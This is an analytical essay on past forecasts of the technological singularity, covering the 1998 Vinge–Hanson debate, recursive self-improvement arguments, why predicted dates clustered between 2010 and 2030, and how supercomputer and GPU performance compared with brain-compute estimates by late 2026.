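In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because conversations about it tended to wander. Thirteen accepted, and Vinge answered them. The debate then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become unimaginable within a billion years. He complained that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI without giving an analysis to support it.

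Vinge had given an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests each new design by letting animals live or die, so it can't work faster than animals live and die. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations even faster would bring a similar jump.

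Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems:

- Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster.
- Computers had become vastly faster over the past century, but progress had hardly sped up at all.

Hal Finney answered that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, but that they would do most of it within a few decades if their total power kept growing. Hanson replied that even if computing power kept growing at the same rate once it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's singularity. The economy would grow about 41% a year, far faster than any large country's ever has, but the growth curve would never become vertical.

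Finney's reply seems right about Hanson's second problem. A calculator that gets a million times faster still can't do research, so past hardware growth is a poor guide to what happens when machines can do research. The first problem is harder to answer, because it suggests that progress depended on something other than the speed of thought. Population growth, writing and trade are obvious candidates.

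Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much smarter machines would follow quickly. His best argument was that the world already has plenty of human-level intelligence, in humans, and cognitive scientists haven't used it to make anyone drastically smarter. He added that even a very fast mind would have to wait for its experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, wrote that if people can model a small insect now and computers become a million times faster, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

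In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised. He described a loop in which a more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. The process takes off if each gain leads to an equal or larger one, but the program gets stuck if the gains shrink. He conceded that it might get stuck at exactly the human level, since people are all about equally intelligent compared with the range of possible minds, and their level might be where every such process stalls.

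But Yudkowsky thought people were weak evidence for this, because nobody can rewrite their own brain. An AI could inspect its code and combine human judgement with a computer's speed. He imagined a Kasparov who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, "blink out for a fraction of a second", and come back having examined a million moves. He concluded that an AI might stay at the human level for years while hardware doubled two or three more times, but for no more than ten years. He offered no calculation for the ten-year limit.

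Vinge conceded little on speed, telling More that he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. He agreed with other commentators that the word "singularity" was misleading if it suggested that anything would become infinite.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. In what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then improves software by the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress in what computers can do. Vinge didn't claim this was true, but he took it seriously. When he ranked the possible outcomes on 15 September, he put a very hard takeoff first and, second, a future with no singularity because people never learned to manage complex software.

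He suggested judging the direction of progress by how programmers built large systems. If they kept using conventional software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, people might be describing the most powerful systems in terms of animals within ten or fifteen years. The neural networks that companies now train on enormous amounts of data fit the second description much better, which supports his expectation of such systems, but not his expectation of a fast transition.

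### AI doing AI research in 2026

Another of Vinge's signs was that the most effective research organisations would no longer be badly short of scientists and engineers. AI companies have since started to measure how much of their own research AI can do.

OpenAI published such measurements on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration*. It estimates that in October, coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, completed 46% of research tasks without human help when those tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents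 ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

Anthropic had used a different measure in September 2026. Based on ratings by its own models, it estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

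These numbers show that AI is taking over research work quickly, but they don't directly measure how much faster research becomes. Suppose agents did 46% of all the work at OpenAI instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then go at most 1.85 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because the 46% covers only tasks of a certain length and people still have to choose the tasks and check the results. The limit rises steeply as the agents' share of the work nears 100%, reaching ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A company could therefore see only a modest speed-up for several years and a very large one soon afterwards.

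A feedback loop also requires the research to produce better AI sooner than it would otherwise have appeared, and neither company's figures establish that. The agents' success rate doubled between March and October, but people might have achieved the same improvement with more computing power and without the agents. Evidence of a loop would be equal improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, along with some reason to think AI's own work was responsible.

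The public record doesn't show this yet. The August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* follows seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including training a small language model quickly, improving the chess program Stockfish, and multiplying large tables of numbers in fewer steps. Language models contributed to the records in two of the seven, but progress didn't clearly speed up in any of them. Mathematical discoveries and the discovery of software flaws did speed up.

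That is decent evidence against a strong loop before August 2026, at least in public research. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which keep many of their best methods secret. Some of the seven problems may also have few easy gains left after years of competition. That would hide an acceleration, as Hanson's argument about harder design tasks implies.

The loop that might now be starting runs mainly through software, unlike the one in Yudkowsky's series. Better code doesn't require a new chip factory, so faster thinking could speed up a larger share of each cycle than in 1996. But researchers still have to test their ideas by training models, which takes time on a limited number of chips. Monitoring those runs is one of the things OpenAI's agents do best, and it frees researchers for other work but doesn't shorten the runs.

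## Why so many predictions fell between 2010 and 2030

Someone who predicted in 2002 that the singularity would arrive in 2020 could have calculated the date from hardware growth. They could also have chosen it because twenty years felt about right, because they hoped to live to see it, or because they had read it somewhere. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different patterns in the predictions. A calculated date should change only when somebody revises the inputs, while a date that is always "twenty years" away moves one year later every year. If forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see, the dates should depend on their ages. Copied dates should come with their source's numbers, including any mistakes.

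### Shared arithmetic

The brain estimates, doubling times and machines that people used in the late 1990s give twelve dates for hardware parity, seven of them between 2010 and 2030. Anyone who did the calculation therefore had a good chance of getting a date in that range, which almost fully explains the hardware dates. This also makes the agreement among forecasters less impressive, because those who extrapolate the same price trend will be right or wrong together.

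The calculation doesn't fully explain the dates for human-level AI, because it leaves out the software. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call one common kind of forecast "Moore's law hence AI", and cite Bostrom's paper and a posting by Eder as examples. They distinguish "grind", which can be done with enough money and hard work, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem, which takes insight. The date when hardware becomes sufficient can serve as a date for AI only if the remaining work is grind, and forecasters often didn't argue that it was.

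The calculation also left predictors a lot of choice. It gave dates from 2004 to 2058 depending on the inputs, so someone who already felt that 2020 was about right could find respectable inputs that produced it. Traders on the nanotechnology market, curves fitted to world population and one enthusiast's gut feeling all pointed to dates between 2010 and 2035 without estimating the brain's computing power. Most of the people behind these dates had probably seen the ones based on the brain, so the two groups can't be treated as independent. Even so, the calculation is unlikely to be the only reason so many predictions fell between 2010 and 2030.

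### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested the suspicion that people always predict AI to be about twenty years away. They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the statements gave a timeline for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range, and compared it with the year of the statement.

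Predictions most often gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, which for someone writing in 2002 means 2017 to 2027. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the range of 16 to 25 years, or 36% of the total. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

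A cynical explanation for this habit, given by Armstrong (2012) in *AI timeline predictions*, is that the forecaster gets credit for working on something important and is "safely retired" when it fails to happen. A kinder explanation is that experts improve with quick feedback, which nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, looked for the reasoning behind the collected dates, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

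The method may have produced some of the pattern. The midpoint rule turns Vinge's 1993 range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a year he never named. Because 2017 was 24 years away, his prediction counts towards the habit. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than about 17 years away.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument, and that column had exactly 62 entries. An AI researcher who explained their reasoning could therefore count as a non-expert, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post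 with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding about what his coding meant had led to the false conclusion.

Armstrong then redid the analysis for four groups. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, who worked specifically towards human-level AI.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
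| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% in the fourth row is probably one person. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But the overall 36% now covers fifteen years, while the original 36% covered ten, so the peak is less sharp than it first seemed. The peak is also about twice as high among AGI researchers and futurists as among other AI researchers, and a habit shared by all predictors wouldn't explain that difference.

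### Dates that moved and dates that stayed

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the same collection. The researchers removed survey results, duplicates, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, then corrected errors and added missing predictions, which left 65. In this version, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI is only 0.13. If everyone had aimed at the same calendar year, the correlation would be −1, because each year that passed would bring the date a year closer. It would be near zero if people habitually placed AI about the same number of years away, regardless of when they made their predictions.

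This is weaker evidence for habit than it looks, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, a short period for telling a fixed date from a moving one. The futurists, who are the most relevant group here, also differed from the rest. Their median date hardly moved, from 2031 in predictions made before 2000 to 2030 in later ones, while the median for all groups together went from 2024 to 2042. There were only eight early futurists and six later ones, so this difference is suggestive at best.

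Good's predicted dates quickly moved later. Muehlhauser traced them through the original sources in his 2016 review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he expected machines to start an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 his date was about 1994, 16 years later than the one he had given eight years earlier. McCarthy, by contrast, gave a range of "five to 500 years" in 1977 and used the same range against Kurzweil a quarter of a century later.

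Vinge, on the other hand, kept his dates. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated his range of 2005 to 2030 and still considered a singularity on that schedule the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. The end of that range had been 37 years away in 1993 and was 20 years away in 2010. Moravec's date for a cheap computer that matches the brain did slip. In 1998 he predicted the 2020s, but according to Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Moravec said in 2009 that it was 20 to 30 years away, which means 2029 to 2039. His date therefore moved back about ten years in eleven years. This may reflect a habit of predicting the same distance ahead, or an honest recalculation after hardware progress slowed.

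The parity dates in the 2005 FAQ by Bats moved in the opposite direction, from 2035 to 2030 and then to 2020. Bats doesn't say who made the earlier calculations or when. If the first was Eder's, from 1993, the remaining wait shrank from 42 years to 15 in twelve years. A shorter doubling time could have caused the whole revision. Forty-two years is 28 doublings at 18 months each, and at 12 months each, 28 doublings starting in 1993 would end in 2021. Moravec and Bostrom had both reported a change of about that size in the late 1990s. Eder may have started from different numbers, so this only shows that the revision is about as large as the arithmetic would produce. But a habit of saying "twenty years" would have moved the date later.

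One reader of Armstrong's post redrew its chart to show which calendar years people had predicted. The reader saw a cluster of early predictions around 2000 and a much larger one in the 2020s and 2030s, with a gap between about 1978 and 1994 when hardly anyone made predictions. Shared arithmetic or copying would explain clusters at fixed years better than habit would. But the reader found the clusters by eye in Microsoft Paint, and another commenter objected that so few points can easily seem to form clusters that aren't there.

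Surveys show that predicted dates can also move when AI improves. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so they weren't just giving a date a constant number of years away.

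### Living to see it

The idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she listed people who had predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two dates matched in every case, but Maes didn't keep the data.

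In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned this into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he proposes that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. His own chart of singularity dates supports this only weakly, because even if the forecasters all lived to 100, only half would see their predicted date.

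Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter claim that dates fall close to the forecaster's death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and in 12 of them (22%) the date was within five years of the expected death, before or after. If dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about 18% would fall that close by chance. If the claim were true, a sixty-year-old would also give a date roughly thirty years closer than a thirty-year-old would. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and years until AI, so old and young forecasters looked about equally far ahead. A few extreme predictions could hide such a pattern, and the dataset includes one for the year 3012, but the two tests use different methods and neither shows much of a pattern.

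Both tests are about human-level AI, which wouldn't necessarily save anyone's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* makes the reasonable point that the effect could be stronger for predictions of a singularity or of copying minds, since people hoped these would let them escape death. The best evidence on those predictions is still Maes's lost data and Kelly's chart.

The best-known forecasts from around 2002 don't fit the law especially well. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, expected a singularity between his mid-twenties and his early forties. Vinge, born in 1944, fits better, since he would turn 86 in the last year of his range. Jimmy Wales, born in 1966, would turn 55 in 2021, his date for cheap brain-scale computing, and 85 in 2051, his date with a thirty-year safety margin. The later date seems to fit the law perfectly, though it would be odd for someone whose hopes were shaping the forecast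 to add such a margin. With a life expectancy of about eighty and dates a few decades away, some matches will happen by accident.

### Copied numbers

The clearest evidence of copying is in the numbers people used. Bats uses all of Kurzweil's inputs for the brain, including 200 signals a second through each connection, and Bostrom's figure of about 5 bits per signal. The figure of 200 is the strongest evidence because it is at least a hundred times too high, and two people who independently looked up how often neurons fire would be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number.

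Enthusiasts also had very little literature to draw on. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the MIRI collection contains only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser explains that early AI researchers had been very optimistic, partly because some thought that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". By the mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard the problem was, and few experts still discussed human-level AI as something for the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that gave useful advice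 in one narrow field.

When the Extropians started discussing dates in the 1990s, the hardware argument had few recent competitors. The argument may also have influenced later experts. Muehlhauser notes that simple hardware extrapolations agree closely with expert opinion, but he thinks Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were so widely known that they may have shaped the experts' views. If they did, the experts' agreement is not fully independent support for the extrapolations.

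It is hard to tell whether forecasters copied one another or did the same arithmetic independently, since they often copied the arithmetic itself. Waltz's prediction may come closest to an independent check. In 1988, the year Moravec's *Mind Children* was published, Waltz gave 2017 as the date for human-level hardware, so he probably didn't take it from the book. His date falls between Moravec's dates for a supercomputer and for a personal computer. But Moravec had been making the argument in print since 1978, and Waltz could have read it earlier.

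### People who didn't give a date

People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten imaginary authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector will find only the early dates. A collector can also record an early prediction and leave out the opposing view. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The MIRI collection included this as a prediction by Kurzweil but had no entry for Kapor.

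The collection came from a narrow range of sources. Muehlhauser found that 18 of its 65 predictions came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists or kept in touch with people who did. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and five from the first AI scientists. The contractors who gathered the data worked for MIRI, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have collected fairly different dates.

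Surveys can help measure publication bias, because they also reach people who would never have published a date. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar people. In about half of the comparisons the survey gave later dates, and in the rest there was little difference. The AI researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. For AGI researchers, the median was 2031 in his interviews and 2033 in public statements. AI Impacts roughly estimates that publication bias makes the median date too early by less than a decade.

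Selection bias may also have made experts' predictions too early. In public statements since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median researcher in other areas of AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that optimists are more likely to go into AGI research, but can't rule out that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

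The earliest expert survey that Muehlhauser found is from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. The famous optimists of the period were a minority, at least by 1972. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005, so nobody can say how much the people who posted dates in 2002 differed from those who didn't.

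### How far ahead people looked

Twelve of the dates people gave between 1993 and January 2003 were their own forecasts of human-level AI, superintelligence or a singularity, not of hardware. They divide as follows, using Armstrong's rule of replacing a range with its midpoint.

| Years ahead | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10–14 | Clemmensen 1996, *Futurist Thought and Singularity* about 1998, Pearson 2002, Yudkowsky 2002 |
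| 15–25 | Vinge 1993, Yudkowsky 1996, Eder 2003 |
| 26–50 | Eder 1993, Bostrom 1997, Hibbert and colleagues 1998, Kurzweil 2001 (two dates) |

Only three of the twelve forecasts are 15 to 25 years ahead. That is 25%, about what one would expect if people had picked at random between 10 and 50 years. So the habit that Armstrong and Sotala described doesn't explain these forecasts, though twelve dates from a few people who knew each other are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

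Muehlhauser suggests a looser explanation that fits all twelve. When people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years may feel like the soonest reasonable answer, and anything beyond fifty may feel overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. In 2002 this would have meant 2012 to 2052, almost exactly the range that enthusiasts gave. But nearly any explanation would fit so wide a range, and this one doesn't explain why dates between 2010 and 2030 were more common than later ones.

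Shared arithmetic is the best-supported explanation for the cluster of dates between 2010 and 2030, because much of the cluster consists of hardware dates. Copying comes next, since Bats's figures show that people copied the method's errors along with the method. Selection almost certainly removed many later dates, but without a survey from the time nobody can tell how many. Wishful dating has the least support, though nobody has tested it properly on singularity dates.

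## What happened to the hardware and the dates

By December 2026, supercomputers had passed every estimate of the brain's computing power in the best-known forecasts, mostly on time. Cheap computers were only just reaching the lowest estimate. AI systems could settle famous mathematical problems but couldn't yet do a research analyst's job without help. Neither human-level AI nor a singularity had arrived by any of the predicted dates that had passed.

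### Supercomputers

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ ops between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, both in the earlier half of his ranges. Kurzweil was slightly too optimistic, since he expected a supercomputer to reach his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, by 2010.

| Brain estimate (ops) | Whose estimate | Forecast | First supercomputer past it |
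|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's middle figure | none | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | by 2010 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom | 2015–2024 | Summit, 2018 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, for spiking neurons | none | Frontier, 2022 |

The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight nearly reached 10¹⁷ FLOP/s two years before Summit. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives its speed as 93 petaflops, or 9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

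LineShine, in Shenzhen, is now the fastest publicly reported supercomputer, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It ranked first in June and November 2026 on the twice-yearly TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). Only five machines on the list exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Growth has slowed. The record doubled about every 13 months from December 1997 to October 2005, every 17 months from then until June 2018, and every 23 months from then until June 2026. The list probably leaves out many large Chinese machines, which may explain some of the recent slowdown. But the November list had only 27 new entries out of 500, the fewest ever, which suggests owners are also replacing these machines more slowly.

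One estimate of the brain's computing power is still higher than LineShine's. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom described the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons from the cortex in great detail on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, nine times LineShine's speed.

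The ranking also depends on the test. TOP500 uses Linpack, which solves a huge set of equations and suits supercomputers well. TOP500 reported in June that LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack. Another test, HPCG, makes the computer spend much more of its time fetching scattered data from memory. LineShine also holds the HPCG record, but with only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. By that measure, the best supercomputer in the world has just reached Kurzweil's estimate and is at about a fifth of Bostrom's. A simulation of neurons that send signals along scattered connections would probably behave more like HPCG than like Linpack.

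AI companies have meanwhile built data centres with far more computing power than anything on the list. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²¹. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹. So if AI still lacks some of the brain's abilities, a shortage of operations per second at the richest companies is unlikely to be the reason.

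### What $1,000 buys

Moravec and Kurzweil both cared most about a computer costing $1,000. In late 2026 the nearest thing to one is a graphics card, a part originally made for drawing video games that also runs neural networks well. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* page lists 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 billion cycles a second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card does

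10,752 × 2.62 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Kampman (2026), in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, found it for $1,799 at the end of November. That works out at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000, a third of Moravec's figure for the brain.

Data-centre chips are better value. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number). That is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers for $1,000. But a buyer can't spend just $1,000, because a single H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, not including the server.

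The dollar has also lost about half its value since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is more like $2,000 today. That buys 6 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers with the graphics card, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers at data-centre prices. Moravec expected cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, and that seems correct, or close enough. His 1988 book had set a lower target of 10¹³ operations per second by 2030, which graphics cards reached for under $1,000 by about 2017.

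Kurzweil's version failed. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2023. The data-centre figure for the end of 2025 is less than 1/200 of that. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chips, $1,000 would buy the amount he expected in about 2039.

Eder's price forecast was surprisingly accurate. In January 2003 he expected a teraflop to cost $30 in 2023. The RTX 5080 costs $32 per teraflop at $1,799, and cost $18 at its 2025 launch price of $999. At his higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching an engineer's brain would take about $3 million of these cards at $1,799 each. That was his threshold for a machine worth buying, although it was meant to cover a complete working computer, not only the cards.

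The graphics card falls much further short of the brain in memory than in speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 10¹⁴ bytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so it would take about 6,000 cards to hold that much. In 1997 Bostrom wrote that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain. The RTX 5080 has one byte for every 3,500 operations per second. The figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, but if it is even roughly right, Bostrom's conclusion no longer holds for cheap hardware.

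### Shorter numbers and specialized chips

Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,801 trillion "AI" operations a second for the same card, 32 times the 32-bit figure. Nvidia gets this number by counting operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and by assuming that half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that the chip can skip. At $1,799 for the card, this comes to 10¹⁵ operations a second for $1,000. Depending on which figure one uses, $1,000 buys either a third of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power or ten times that estimate. The difference between the two figures is five doublings, or eight and a half years at the recent rate.

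Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which physicists and engineers need because small errors build up in long calculations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and points out that AI training typically runs faster on shorter numbers. Shorter numbers also seem fairer for comparisons with the brain, whose signals are too noisy to need 64 bits.

Specialized chips also complicate the comparison with the brain, because Moravec's MIPS measured general-purpose instructions, which can compare, branch, and follow any program. The fastest circuits in an AI chip do little except multiply tables of numbers. If human-level AI had required programs full of rules and exceptions, these circuits would have been almost useless for it, and the comparison would have to use much lower speeds. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, so the specialized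 speed counts for them. Moravec would have had trouble objecting, because he had rated Deep Blue's chess chips by the general-purpose speed needed to do the same job.

Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the average. But Google designs that chip for its own use, and Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. All these figures are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach.

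### The doubling time got longer

The forecasters' doubling time of 12 to 18 months described their own period well. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several histories of computing prices. One is by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that computing power per dollar grew about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001, doubling every 14 months. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec's *Mind Children*, so his estimate is not a fully independent check, but other series gave similar rates.

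| Period | What the researchers measured | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2001 | Nordhaus's index of computing per dollar | 14 months |
| about 1990–2015 | AI Impacts' summary of several series | 14 months |
| 2006–2021 | 470 graphics processors, 32-bit | 30 months |
| 2011–2017 | the cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 3 to 5 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 20 months |

The 30-month figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis that also looked separately at the processors AI researchers used. Those processors' computing power per dollar doubled every 25 months, but Epoch AI suspected that researchers had simply started buying better ones. Using 16-bit numbers made no significant difference to the trend.

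The latest figure, 20 months, is uncertain because it covers only three years. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Bostrom's caution looks justified in hindsight. He trusted Moore's law to hold for about fifteen years from 1997, and the slowest period in the table begins just before the end of that time. Finney's prediction of a "big wall" by 2007 was wrong, because computing power per dollar doubled about eight times in that decade rather than fewer than five. Growth did slow, but several years later than he predicted.

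Kurzweil had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. His formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025, but the average AI chip delivered less than a thousandth of that on 16-bit numbers. The formula had predicted that lower level by the middle of 2016, so the hardware was nine years late. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues, however, that Kurzweil's trend continued almost unchanged from 1900 to 2023. A nine-year delay is easy to miss on a graph that covers more than a century and more than twenty powers of ten, but it matters a great deal when predicting a date.

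Computing got more expensive for ordinary buyers in 2026. The RTX 5080 graphics card launched at $999, but its typical price was about $1,460 in June and $1,500 in August, according to Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026), which connects the increases across the range with a shortage of memory chips. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported that it cost $2,000 by late October. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the rise for graphics cards generally at 35% in three months. Kampman (2026), in *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*, treated $1,199 as a bargain for the next model down in November. These increases show that the price of a fixed amount of computing can rise, though one year of shortages doesn't end a century-long trend.

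### Vinge's review in 2010

Vinge looked back at the forecasts in notes for a talk to AI researchers on 15 July 2010. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and Vinge judged that hardware still seemed to be on track with Moravec's forecast. He saw the clearest progress in AI in how computer models and statistical methods had come to dominate the sciences. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and automatic translation to be "profoundly interesting".

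Vinge thought researchers would eventually achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for. If they didn't, he wrote, the remaining problems would themselves be revelations. He had described several routes to a singularity in 1993, and he now added another, a world filled with tiny networked sensors and processors. He considered the number of routes one of the strongest arguments that a singularity would happen.

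In the review, Vinge is candid about the schedule but doesn't question it much. The fastest computers had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power for five years, but Vinge didn't discuss whether the absence of human-level AI counted against the forecast. He had, however, predicted in 1993 that the software would come after the hardware. Having several routes to a singularity also makes one more likely only if the routes can succeed independently. Sixteen years after the review, nearly all the progress towards superhuman ability has come from AI.

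### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems now do some kinds of intellectual work better than any person. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, with the help of AI. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

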